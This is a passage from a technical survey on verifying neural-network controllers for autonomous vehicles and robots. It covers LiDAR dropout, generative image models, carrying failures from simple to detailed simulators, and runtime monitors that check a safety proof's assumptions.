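| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | Yes | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | No | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | Yes | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | Yes | 83% | 9 of 10 |

For the three verified controllers, the theorem rules out every crash in the model with ideal rays. The missing rays are the only change, so they must have caused the simulated crashes. The proof assumes ideal rays, so it does not cover a hallway where rays go missing.

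The evidence about the real car is less direct. The simulation shows that missing rays are enough to cause such crashes, but it doesn't rule out other causes in the hallway. Still, the controllers that crashed most in the simulation also crashed most in reality, and covering the reflective surfaces, which mainly affects the LiDAR, prevented most of the real crashes. Ten runs per controller are too few to tell whether the remaining differences between simulation and reality are due to chance.

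Missing rays are more dangerous than ordinary noise. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested a DDPG controller with 64 neurons per layer from the F1/10 study. They either removed three or five rays from its simulated scans or added random errors of up to 0.9 or 1.0 metres. The random errors led to fewer crashes, although errors of that size are large in a hallway 1.5 metres wide.

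Ivanov and colleagues also tried to train networks that could cope with missing rays, but did not succeed with the algorithms they had.

### Learning where the rays go missing

Another option is to add the reflections to the verified model. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) does this with 115 recordings from the real F1/10 runs. It calls noise benign if it changes gradually as the vehicle moves, as blur does, and adversarial if it appears and disappears abruptly, as missing rays do. Adversarial noise in this sense does not require an attack on the sensor.

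A neural network that outputs distances directly is a poor model of missing rays. Because it is a continuous function, it produces every distance between a wall at 0.75 metres and open space, and a proof would have to cover these readings even though they never occur. Waite and colleagues instead trained a classifier that predicts which rays are missing at each position and heading of the car. The model then sets those rays to the maximum range and leaves the others at their ideal values.

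They tested the classifier by simulating four of the original controllers with it and comparing the share of safe runs with the results from the uncovered hallway. With the version they later used in the proof, the simulated shares were 88%, 92%, 98% and 29%, while the real ones were 80%, 90%, 90% and 0%. The model therefore distinguishes the bad controller from the good ones, but is somewhat too optimistic about all four. (Waite and colleagues describe all four as already verified, but Verisig had run out of time on two of them in the original study.)

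For the proof, they added a small network meant to restore the missing rays before the scan reaches the controller. They then verified that the car takes the turn safely from a 20-centimetre range of starting positions. This took 8,236 separate analyses averaging three hours each, or nearly three years of processor time, partly because the classifier may produce two outputs when the car's position is uncertain, and the tool then has to analyze both.

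The new theorem is much closer to the real hallway than the old one, but it still assumes that rays go missing exactly where the classifier predicts. The classifier got at least one ray wrong in 13% of the recorded scans. Waite and colleagues had too few recordings to set some aside, so they measured this on the same scans they had used for training. On some scans, the error changed the steering command by the full 30 degrees between hard left and hard right. The proof also used one of the good controllers, which was safe in nine out of ten runs in the uncovered hallway even without the restoring network. Waite and colleagues left a test on the real car to future work.

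### Error bounds for different regions

Geng and colleagues do not model the scan. They consider systems in which one network estimates a few quantities from the scan or image, such as the car's position, and a separate controller acts on the estimate. The proof then needs only a bound on the estimate's error. They obtain this bound from recorded runs by conformal prediction, which picks it from a sorted list of errors, as Qin and colleagues did for distances between runs.

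Since the steps of a run are not independent, one could compute a separate bound for each step and divide the allowed failure probability among them, but this uses data inefficiently. For 95% confidence over 90 steps, each bound may fail with a probability of at most 1 in 1,800, which requires at least 1,799 recorded runs.

Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions instead, and give each region its own bound. With seven regions that share the 5% equally, each bound may fail with probability 1 in 140, so 139 runs are enough. The bounds can also be tight where perception works well, even if it works poorly in a few other regions.

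In their first test, a simulated car had to climb a hill using blurred camera images. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36 over the whole run, compared with 5.51 for the best method whose bounds depended on time. The bounds held in 95.2% of 2,000 new runs. The analysis took 256 hours instead of 48 because reachable sets that overlap two regions have to be split. They also obtained smaller reachable sets for a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR, using regions defined by two state variables.

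These bounds come from recorded runs, so they hold only under the conditions of those runs. Bounds calibrated in a hallway with covered surfaces would not apply once someone removes the covers.

### Racing cars in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on small racing cars has narrowed the gap between simulation and reality for typical driving. *R-CARLA* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic sensor data and feeds it through the car's complete software. The difference between simulated and real lap times was 69%, 92% and 87% smaller on three tracks than with a simulation that leaves out part of this chain. This is good evidence that the simulated sensors are realistic on average, but lap times provide little evidence about a rare group of missing rays.

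Many studies still represent sensor error as simple random noise. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds uniform noise to each of the 21 rays in the F1/10 model. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the LiDAR scan when training a controller for a real car. Gaussian noise narrow enough to match normal readings almost never produces a 4-metre error, let alone the same error in ten consecutive scans. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025), a survey, warns that learned controllers may overfit to what their simulator leaves out.

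Tests with deliberate sensor faults are more relevant to a proof. Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend partial sensing dropout, added delay and changes in friction as standard stress tests. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) uses controlled LiDAR faults to compare two controllers that have to overtake a slower car, but only in simulation.

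Results on hardware are also encouraging. In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), a one-tenth-scale car drove around up to eight obstacles without hitting any, even though its planner, which samples possible trajectories before acting, relied on a value function learned in a simulation without LiDAR noise. However, even 20 runs without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Motion capture also tracked the car's position, so LiDAR faults could affect only the car's view of the obstacles.

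Filtering the scan before the controller uses it can remove some faults. The robot in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reduces 1,080 rays to 11 distances between 0 and 3 metres, and averages them over three to five scans. The paper applies a safety proof from simulation to the real robot, provided the filtered distances stay within the bounds used in the proof.

This condition is easy to check, but a false reading can satisfy it. Suppose a wall is half a metre away and the filter treats a missing ray as 3 metres. The average of five scans is 1 metre after one bad scan and 3 metres after five. Both values are within the bounds. A proof that every filtered scan leads to an acceptable command would still hold, but it wouldn't show that the robot avoids walls, because that also requires the distances to be roughly right.

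### Camera images from a generative model

A camera has no simple formula like the one for ideal LiDAR, so *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) trains a neural network to generate the images. The network's inputs are the position and heading of a taxiing aircraft and two extra numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a centre-line dash is in view. The paper connects this generator to the controller and proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the paper narrows the range of the two extra numbers because extreme values gave unrealistic images.

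Julian and colleagues had driven this controller off the taxiway with adaptive stress testing, so it has both a proof and a recorded failure. The two results are compatible if at least one of the disturbed images lies outside the generator's range. To measure how well the generator covers real images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. On this scale, changing one pixel from white to black moves an image by 1. Julian and colleagues caused the failure by changing each of the 128 pixels by at most 0.028, which moves an image by at most 0.32. The controller may therefore react differently to a real image and a generated one even when the distance between them is small.

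*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) addresses this by requiring only that the controller produce the same command from the generated image as from the real one. This is closer to what a safety proof needs, but someone has to check the match again whenever the controller changes.

In the newest results, the analysis that reached a verdict on every case used the less realistic model of the camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analysed a car that brakes for an obstacle and divided its starting states into 10,000 cells. Using an existing generator of greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in all the others. But that generator's images scored only 0.45 for structural similarity to the simulated camera frames, where 1 means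 identical. Their own generator for colour images scored 0.82, and with it they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided. The colour generator's extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so the theorem at least specifies which conditions it is meant to cover. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either generator to the camera it replaces.

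## Carrying a failure from a simple model to a detailed simulator

A failure search can also start with the simple model, where runs take less compute. If it finds a crash there, someone has to check whether anything similar happens in the detailed simulator. A crash that exists only in $M$ prevents a proof about $M$ but doesn't show that $S$ is unsafe, because behaviour inclusion allows $M$ to do more than $S$. An engineer who judges the crash spurious will probably shrink $W$ until the crash disappears and then retry the proof. If that judgement is wrong, the smaller $W$ excludes something the simulator does, and the new proof won't transfer to $S$.

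### Why the same disturbances often miss

The obvious check is to replay the recorded disturbances in the detailed simulator. Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² when a pedestrian steps into the road, so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. In the simple simulator, the pedestrian steps out when the car is 12 metres away, and the car hits them at 2.3 m/s. In the detailed simulator, the car accelerated slightly more slowly beforehand, so it is 13 metres away at the same moment and stops nearly half a metre before reaching the pedestrian.

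The replay does not end in a collision, but one is still possible in the detailed simulator. If the pedestrian waits another 0.1 seconds, the car is only 11.9 metres away when they move, and it hits them at 2.6 m/s. The replay misses this collision because the recorded disturbances fix when the pedestrian moves but not where the car is at that moment.

Trajectories drift apart like this even when the setups match. *MultiDrive* (Kaufeld, Moller et al., 2025) ran one motion planner in a 2D simulator, where the car follows its plan exactly, and in BeamNG.tech, which simulates the vehicle's physics. The cars started in the same positions and orientations, but their paths separated sideways, most in sharp turns.

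Such differences often change whether a test counts as a failure. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe a 70-metre road with three curves where the same lane-keeping network stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. When they searched for failures in a single simulator, only 47% of the failures they found occurred in all three. When they ran every scenario in two simulators during the search and favoured those on which the two agreed, the share rose to 70%.

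The share of failures that recur can be much lower when one simulator is far simpler than the other. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, using two automated driving systems. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, mostly because the system passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of all scenarios produced a failure in both. According to the published rates, fewer than one in ten of the simple simulator's failures recurred in the detailed one, although the paper is inconsistent about which simulator produced more of the unmatched failures.

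These experiments repeated each scenario without adapting it to the second simulator. They measure how often an exact replay reproduces the failure, so a failure that would recur only if the pedestrian waited another 0.1 seconds would count as a miss.

Sometimes a counterexample in $M$ can't be replayed exactly in the simulator. It may consist of abstract errors $w_k$, such as 0.5 m/s² of missing deceleration, while the simulator accepts only physical inputs such as wind or brake temperature.

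If the simple and detailed trajectories stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other throughout under the same disturbances, then replaying a simple run that goes more than $\varepsilon$ inside the unsafe set is certain to produce an unsafe detailed run. But many crashes that a search finds barely enter the unsafe set, especially if the search looks for the most likely failure.

### The backward algorithm

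Koren and colleagues use the simple failure as a guide for a new search in the detailed simulator. They adapted the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen had devised for the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It trains an agent from a single example run, starting near the end. The adapted version works as follows:

1. Find a failure in the simple simulator with adaptive stress testing, and record its disturbances.
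2. Run these disturbances in the detailed simulator and save the states. This run doesn't have to end in a crash.
3. Load the state ten steps before the end. From there, train a reinforcement learning agent to choose the remaining disturbances, with the usual AST reward.
4. When a batch of training runs contains a failure, move the start four steps earlier and continue training the same agent.
5. If the agent reaches its limit of training rounds without a failure, move the start earlier anyway. After five consecutive moves without a failure, reject the candidate as spurious.
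6. Otherwise, continue until the start reaches the beginning of the run.

Starting near the end of the run keeps the first search small. If each step offered just two choices, the last ten steps could play out in 1,024 ways, compared with about $10^{15}$ for a full run of 50 steps. Each later stage starts slightly earlier and adds only a few new steps, because the agent has already learned how to cause a failure from the previous stage's starting point.

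The original algorithm moves the starting point earlier in the example run only when the agent does at least as well as the example. Koren and colleagues relaxed this rule because the end of the example run was sometimes too unlike any failure in the detailed simulator. Allowing a few unsuccessful stages gives the agent a chance to change something earlier in the run.

Any failure found in step 3 or later is already a complete failure of the detailed simulator, because the replayed disturbances lead from the original start to the loaded state and the agent's disturbances lead from there to the crash. Moving the start earlier means the agent can look for a more likely version of the failure. If the loaded states were instead copied from the simple simulator, the detailed simulator might never reach them, so a crash would count only once the start had moved all the way back to the original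 one.

### Counting the simple steps too

Koren and colleagues tested the method on a car that approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s while a pedestrian tries to cross. The car ignores the pedestrian until they enter the street, then treats them like a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. In each of four studies, the simple simulator differed from the detailed one in a single way:

- It used time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1. For the replay, they repeated each disturbance five times.
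- It rounded every state variable to one decimal place.
- It left out the tracker, a filter that smooths noisy measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.
- It used a much simpler perception system. The detailed car sensed the pedestrian with 30 LiDAR beams and built a map of occupied space from the readings.

They trained the agent both from scratch and starting from the policy (the network that chooses disturbances) learned in the simple simulator. For comparison, they also ran AST directly in the detailed simulator.

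| What the simple simulator changes | Simple steps | Detailed steps, from scratch | Detailed steps, policy loaded | Detailed steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Rounded state | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No tracker | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| Perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 135,000 |

The backward algorithm, when trained from scratch, needed 5% to 44% as many steps in the detailed simulator as direct search. Loading the policy from the simple simulator reduced the number further, to as little as 6% in the second and third studies. In the perception study, the old policy couldn't be reused because the two simulators take different disturbances. Koren and colleagues instead replayed the pedestrian's movements with the sensor noise set to zero, and the agent had to learn how to use the noise.

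Whether the method saves time overall depends on how long a simple step takes compared with a detailed one. In the tracker study, training from scratch saved 26,200 detailed steps but took 112,000 simple ones, so it saves time only if a detailed step takes more than 4.3 times as long as a simple one. With the policy loaded, the threshold drops to 2.7. The ratio can be smaller than that in practice, since a detailed test in the SimFusion experiments took only 1.8 to 4 times as long as a simple one. In the perception study, the method saves time even if both kinds of step take equally long.

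The method is most attractive when the detailed simulator is very slow. In a final test with DriveSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator, Koren and colleagues ran 265,450 steps in a simple model, then found a failure after 4,060 steps in DriveSim, which took 10 hours. They did not run a direct search in DriveSim, but at the same speed, the 44,800 steps of direct search in the first study would have taken more than four and a half days.

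The failures found with the backward algorithm were also more likely than those from direct search in all four comparisons. But Koren and colleagues report only one result per method in each study. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so the large savings are more convincing than the smaller differences.

### Choosing a simulator for each query

The backward algorithm finishes its work in the simple simulator before it moves to the detailed one. Multi-fidelity methods switch between simulators during the search. ("Fidelity" here means the level of detail.)

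Bayesian optimisation is a common basis for them. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the outcome of untested scenarios and how uncertain each prediction is, and uses this to choose the next test. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, extend it to several simulators. Let $e$ describe a scenario, for example by the starting speeds of the cars, and let $\rho(e)$ be the safety margin, which is negative if the run fails. They assume that the margins in the two simulators are related by

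$$\rho_{\text{detailed}}(e) = \eta\,\rho_{\text{simple}}(e) + g(e),$$

where $\eta$ is a constant and $g$ is a correction that varies with the scenario. The method learns both from the tests. A simple run therefore also provides information about the detailed simulator, and more of it where $g$ is well known. For the next test, the method picks the scenario and simulator with the largest expected gain in information about the worst scenario, divided by the cost of the run.

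*Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) describes an earlier version, which assumed that a detailed run needed five times as much computation as a simple one. In a pole-balancing task, it reduced the number of detailed runs by up to 20%. The 2024 version calculates this ratio by multiplying the ratio of running times by a measure of how similar the trajectories are. It therefore treats an inaccurate simulator as needing more computation than its running time suggests.

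In five case studies, the new version reduced this adjusted cost per real counterexample by 2.7% to 70%, compared with Bayesian optimisation in the detailed simulator alone. With two simulators, it ran 73% to 92% of its tests in the simple one. For the same number of tests, though, searching only the detailed simulator found more real counterexamples in four of the five studies. The reduction comes from running tests in the simple simulator, so it depends on the cost ratio being right.

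A counterexample counts as real in these studies if it also produces a failure in the most detailed simulator available. For highway driving, that simulator was highway-env at its default step rate, where Euler integration can itself cause crashes, so a failure confirmed there may still be spurious.

In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues vary only the frame rate of one driving simulator, from 10 to 60 updates per simulated second. Their method chooses a promising scenario, then the lowest frame rate at which it predicts almost the same score as at 60. They found that standard multi-fidelity optimisation relied too heavily on low frame rates early on, when it had little data from high ones, so their method forces a run at the highest rate with a probability of 10%. Averaged over the whole search,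 it was 16.8% more efficient than Bayesian optimisation at the highest rate, but by the end the two did not differ significantly.

They chose this approach because the frame rate barely affected the score in 92.5% of 1,000 random scenarios. That figure is less reassuring for a failure search, which deliberately looks for unusual scenarios. In the SimFusion experiments, the simulators disagreed mainly on dangerous scenarios.

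SimFusion tries to predict when the simple and detailed simulators will disagree. It runs a set of scenarios in both and trains a classifier to estimate, from a scenario's settings, how likely the two are to agree. During the search, a scenario goes to the simple simulator if the estimate is above 80%, and to the detailed one otherwise. In the same amount of time, this found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search with the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs.

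Much of this gain seems to come from mixing simulators, even when the choice between them is random. With FrenetiX, one of the two driving systems, SimFusion found an average of 44 confirmed failures per search, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone. It found 22% more than a version that chose the simulator at random, which implies about 36 for random choice. The classifier therefore accounts for about 8 of the 28 additional failures.

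Reinforcement learning can also switch simulators during a search. The method in Beard and Baheri (2022), *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. After enough well-tested actions in a row, it moves to the more detailed simulator. If it then meets too many unfamiliar actions, it returns to the simpler simulator, where exploring them takes less computation. It also uses what it learns in the detailed simulator to correct its model of the simple one, whereas the backward algorithm passes information in only one direction. At the end, it checks every failure in the most detailed simulator.

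Beard and Baheri tested this on a four-by-four grid in which an adversary tries to intercept a robot. The simple simulator ignored puddles that slow movement. Early in the search, their method found up to six times as many failures per sample as learning in the detailed simulator alone, but the advantage disappeared once learning converged. The method works only for problems with discrete states and actions, so it would need substantial changes to work in a realistic driving simulator.

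### What a rejection establishes

One crashing run in the detailed simulator confirms a failure there, but a rejection means only that a particular search found no such run within its budget.

Koren and colleagues report several cases in which the backward algorithm found no failure with the loaded policy but did find one when started from scratch. They suspect that training in the simple simulator had left the policy with too little variation to explore. They recommend trying the loaded policy first, since it is often much faster, and starting from scratch if that finds nothing.

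The rejection rule also leaves part of the run untested. In the first study, a detailed run has 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the first stages all fail, the search's starting point moves back from ten steps before the end to at most 30, and the algorithm then rejects the candidate. Every attempt has replayed the first two seconds exactly as recorded. If a crash in the detailed simulator requires the pedestrian to move differently in those two seconds, this search cannot find it.

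The experiments also do not show how often the rule is right, because the algorithm found a failure in every published case study. Testing the rule would require candidates whose status is already known. For example, one could take failures in the simple model that are known to have a counterpart in the detailed simulator and count how many the algorithm rejects.

That rate affects how many real failures the search wrongly rejects. Suppose half of 100 candidates have a counterpart in the detailed simulator and the search finds 80% of those. It confirms 40 candidates and rejects 60, but 10 of the 60, or one in six, are real failures of the detailed simulator.

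Even a perfect check of every candidate would miss failures that have no counterpart in the simple simulator. Koren and colleagues warn that a search guided by failures from the simple simulator may be worse at finding these. The SimFusion experiments suggest that such failures are common. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency braking task and 16% failed with FrenetiX. These methods are therefore unsuitable for estimating how often a system fails, unless the estimate corrects for how they choose scenarios.

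Finding the cause of a failure, for example with the step-size test, gives better evidence that the failure is spurious. Even if a coarse time step caused the crash, slightly different disturbances may still produce a similar crash in the corrected simulator, so the search has to be repeated there.

If an engineer wants to shrink $W$ to exclude the rejected crash, the detailed runs from the unsuccessful search can be used to check the smaller set. They contain thousands of steps close to the suspected failure, each with a residual. If any residual lies outside the smaller set, the new model excludes behavior that already occurred in the simulator.

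## Monitoring the proof's assumptions in the detailed system

A safety proof can be useful even if nobody can show that the verified model covers the whole simulator, because the inclusion argument also works for a single run. If a run starts in $X_0$ and $M$ allows each of its steps, that run is safe. A program called an assumption monitor can check these conditions during the run and report whether the theorem applies. It performs the same test as the replay of a crash, but on every run, including those that end safely.

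In a simulator, the monitor separates the runs the theorem covers from those it doesn't. On a real machine, it can also trigger a fallback action, such as braking, when a condition fails.

### Deriving the check from the model

Engineers can easily make a mistake when writing the conditions by hand. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives them from the verified model inside a theorem prover, which also proves that the resulting formula is correct.

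The method uses two kinds of formula from differential dynamic logic, the logic of the highway proof. As Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains, $[\alpha]\,Q$ means that $Q$ is true after every run of the program $\alpha$, while $\langle\alpha\rangle\,Q$ means that $Q$ is true after at least one run. A safety theorem makes a claim about every run. A monitor only has to establish that at least one run of the model leads from the recorded state $x$ to the next recorded state $x^+$, so the derivation starts from

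$$\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x = x^+).$$

Their running example is a water tank whose level $x$ must stay between 0 and $m$. At least once every $\tau$ seconds, a controller chooses a flow $f$. The flow may be anything from −1 (draining) to $(m-x)/\tau$, the largest inflow that cannot overfill the tank before the next decision. The derivation has three steps:

1. Replace the model's endless loop with a single pass, because consecutive records are one pass apart.
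2. Translate each instruction into logic. "Choose any flow" becomes "there exists a flow", and the differential equation becomes its solution.
3. Replace the unknown flow and duration with the recorded values $f^+$ and $t^+$.

The result is simple arithmetic:

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\tau}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+t^+, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \tau, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x^+ \ge 0.$$

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if a run begins in an allowed state and every consecutive pair of records passes this check, then every recorded state is safe. Checking only the safety requirement would detect an overflow only after it had happened. The derived formula fails as soon as the controller chooses too large a flow, while the level is still acceptable.

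The monitor doesn't need to record variables that the model lacks. In the braking example, it would raise an alarm at 2.5 seconds, after the first half-second of brake fade, without measuring the brake temperature. However, it compares only recorded states. To cover the time between records, Mitsch and Platzer need a bound on how far the real dynamics can depart from the model.

The equation $x^+ = x + f^+t^+$ is also too strict for real sensors, since any measurement noise would break it. One solution is to include the noise in the model before proving it safe. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, instead check only what the safety proof needs. In their example, a robot may drive towards an obstacle at speed $v$ only if it cannot reach the obstacle within $\tau$ seconds. If $d^+$ is the measured distance after $t^+$ seconds, the monitor requires

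$$d^+ \ge v\,(\tau - t^+),$$

which means that the robot still has room to continue at the same speed until its next decision is due.

Suppose the robot is 20 centimetres from the obstacle, drives at 10 cm/s and decides at least every 0.22 seconds. After 0.2 seconds, the model predicts a distance of 18 centimetres. If the obstacle has moved and the sensor reads 15, the exact equation fails, but the relaxed check passes because it requires only 0.2 centimetres. The robot is still safe, because its next decision will use the measured distance. The relaxed check therefore raises fewer false alarms, but it does not detect that an obstacle moved when it was stationary in the model. Computing the residuals as well helps to find such differences between model and simulator.

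### Controller monitors and plant monitors

A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the machine. If the model does not allow the command, the monitor replaces it with a fallback that the proof covers, so the safety guarantee holds however bad the original command was. The monitor that replaced forbidden actions with braking in highway-env was a controller monitor, so it could not detect the simulator's Euler error.

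A plant monitor checks how the machine moved after a command. When the monitor raises an alarm, the machine has already done something that the model excludes, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the fallback will work. Bohrer and colleagues describe any fallback then as a best effort. Their program exits its control loop and returns control to the user's unverified code.

The fading brakes show why. When the plant monitor raises its alarm at 2.5 seconds, the car is travelling at 8.5 m/s and has 10.4 metres left. The proof's fallback is to brake, but the brakes have faded, and at 3 m/s² the car needs 12.0 metres to stop. A second braking system that raised the total to 3.5 m/s² would prevent the crash, but guaranteeing this would take a new proof that includes the second system.

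Mitsch and Platzer recover part of the guarantee with a prediction monitor. The monitor lets the machine carry out a command only if the proof's invariant would hold in every state the machine could reach by the next check, assuming its motion differs from the model by no more than a stated bound. If the bound is correct, the machine is still safe when the plant monitor raises an alarm, and the next step is also safe if the fallback passes the same test. Without such a bound, no monitor can guarantee safety, because the machine could do anything between two checks.

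In one simulation, a water tank had a maximum level of 1 and was checked every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejected an excessive inflow and drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unexpected inflow raised the level by 0.1 more than the model predicted. The check of the whole model detected this at 14 seconds, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing. A controller monitor alone would have missed the disturbance because the command was acceptable.

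Bohrer and colleagues tested their monitors on a small robot that started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres away and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. In simulations with large disturbances or an obstacle that moved towards the robot, the plant monitor raised an alarm. Stopping also prevented a collision in these runs, but the theorem did not guarantee this.

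Proofs can also depend on assumptions about a perception network's output. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the camera and the network out of the proof. They model the controller and the plant with finitely many states, and compute which sequences of position estimates keep the system safe. This is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, so it does not exclude any network whose estimates would keep the system safe. A monitor can then check the network's estimates against it. But a taxiing aircraft may have no other source for its true position, and the monitor then has only the estimates to check. It must reject every sequence that might be unsafe for some true position, so it raises more false alarms.

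### Checking Autoware against a proved model

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies this approach to Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars. Autoware's planner outputs a series of waypoints, each with a target speed, and its trajectory follower computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow them.

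The verified model adapts an earlier model of a ground robot and describes one waypoint as seen from the car. Let $x$ be the distance to the waypoint straight ahead, $y$ its distance to the left, $v$ the car's speed, $a$ its acceleration and $k$ the curvature of its path. Then

$$x' = v\,(ky - 1), \qquad y' = -v\,k\,x, \qquad v' = a.$$

The controller in the model may choose any curvature and acceleration that meet three main conditions, given a position tolerance and a speed tolerance:

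- The waypoint lies within the position tolerance of the arc along which the car is steering.
- The acceleration is between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², and the car does not roll backwards.
- The car's speed is within the speed tolerance of the target speed, or there is still enough room to correct it before the car reaches the waypoint.

Ishii proved two theorems about this model in KeYmaera X. The safety theorem states that the waypoint always stays close to the car's arc, and that whenever the car is within the position tolerance of the waypoint, its speed is right. The liveness theorem states that, as long as the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of accelerations will bring the car to the waypoint at the right speed.

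Ishii then wrote a monitor for the conditions by hand and ran Autoware on 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators, using a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo. The simple simulator moves the car with the same kind of bicycle model as the proof, while AWSIM uses a game engine's physics. The recorded driving was analyzed in windows, each starting at every fiftieth step and ending when the car reached the waypoint it was aiming for at that step. Depending on the tolerances, there were 2,651 to 2,817 windows in the simple simulator and 1,972 to 2,054 in AWSIM.

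The following table gives the percentage of windows in each category, with the simple simulator first and AWSIM second. A car that arrived at the wrong speed counts as a miss.

| Position tolerance | Speed tolerance | Start not allowed | Met conditions, reached waypoint | Broke conditions, reached waypoint | Broke conditions, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.8 m/s | 9.4 / 11.2 | 83.9 / 77.3 | 1.1 / 1.2 | 5.7 / 10.3 |
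| 0.05 m | 0.8 m/s | 9.5 / 12.7 | 63.9 / 43.7 | 6.6 / 3.8 | 20.1 / 39.8 |
| 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | 9.5 / 11.4 | 84.9 / 80.7 | 1.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 5.6 |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 9.5 / 11.2 | 70.4 / 66.5 | 3.0 / 2.8 | 17.2 / 19.5 |
| 0.2 m | 3.2 m/s | 9.4 / 11.1 | 84.6 / 77.7 | 4.5 / 6.4 | 1.5 / 4.8 |

No window met the conditions and missed the waypoint, in either simulator, at any of the 42 combinations of tolerances that Ishii tried.

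With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the proof covered 83.9% of windows in the simple simulator and 77.3% in AWSIM. A broken condition was a good warning sign of a missed waypoint. Of the windows that started in an allowed state and then broke a condition, 84% missed the waypoint in the simple simulator and 90% in AWSIM.

Tighter tolerances make the theorem stronger but reduce the number of windows it covers. With a tolerance of 0.05 metres, coverage fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and to 43.7% in AWSIM, where the car followed its path less accurately. Looser tolerances increased coverage only slightly. Raising the speed tolerance from 0.8 to 3.2 m/s turned most of the misses into successes, but those windows still broke the conditions. This may be partly because the acceleration limit does not depend on the tolerances, and the recorded commands occasionally reached 2.5 m/s².

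Ishii concludes that Autoware's accuracy is about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s, because at these settings more than 98% of successful windows also met the conditions in both simulators. That share can be high even when the proof covers less than half of all windows, as in AWSIM at 0.05 metres and 0.8 m/s, where it was still 92%.

### Why no window met the conditions and missed

Ishii takes the absence of such windows as confirmation that the monitor is sound, but only part of this result follows from the theorems. By the liveness theorem, some sequence of accelerations reaches the waypoint, but Autoware need not choose it. Suppose a car should pass a waypoint on a straight road at 5.8 m/s, but stops 10 metres before it and never moves again. The car still meets all the conditions, because it needs only 8.3 metres to accelerate to 5 m/s, the lowest speed within the tolerance. The proof therefore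 does not guarantee the arrivals observed in the experiment.

The analysis probably would not have counted the stopped car either. Before counting, Ishii excluded windows whose recording did not extend to the waypoint, which would have removed any car that met the conditions but never arrived.

A car that meets the conditions when it draws level with its waypoint can hardly miss. At that moment, the first condition places the waypoint within the position tolerance of the car on any ordinary road, and the third requires the right speed. The absence of misses therefore helps check that the monitor and the recordings are consistent, but it adds little evidence that the theorem can predict success from further away.

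The monitor also doesn't separately check that the car moved as the equations predict between steps. The conditions partly make up for this because they use the car's recorded position and speed at every step, so a car that slides off its arc will soon break the first condition.

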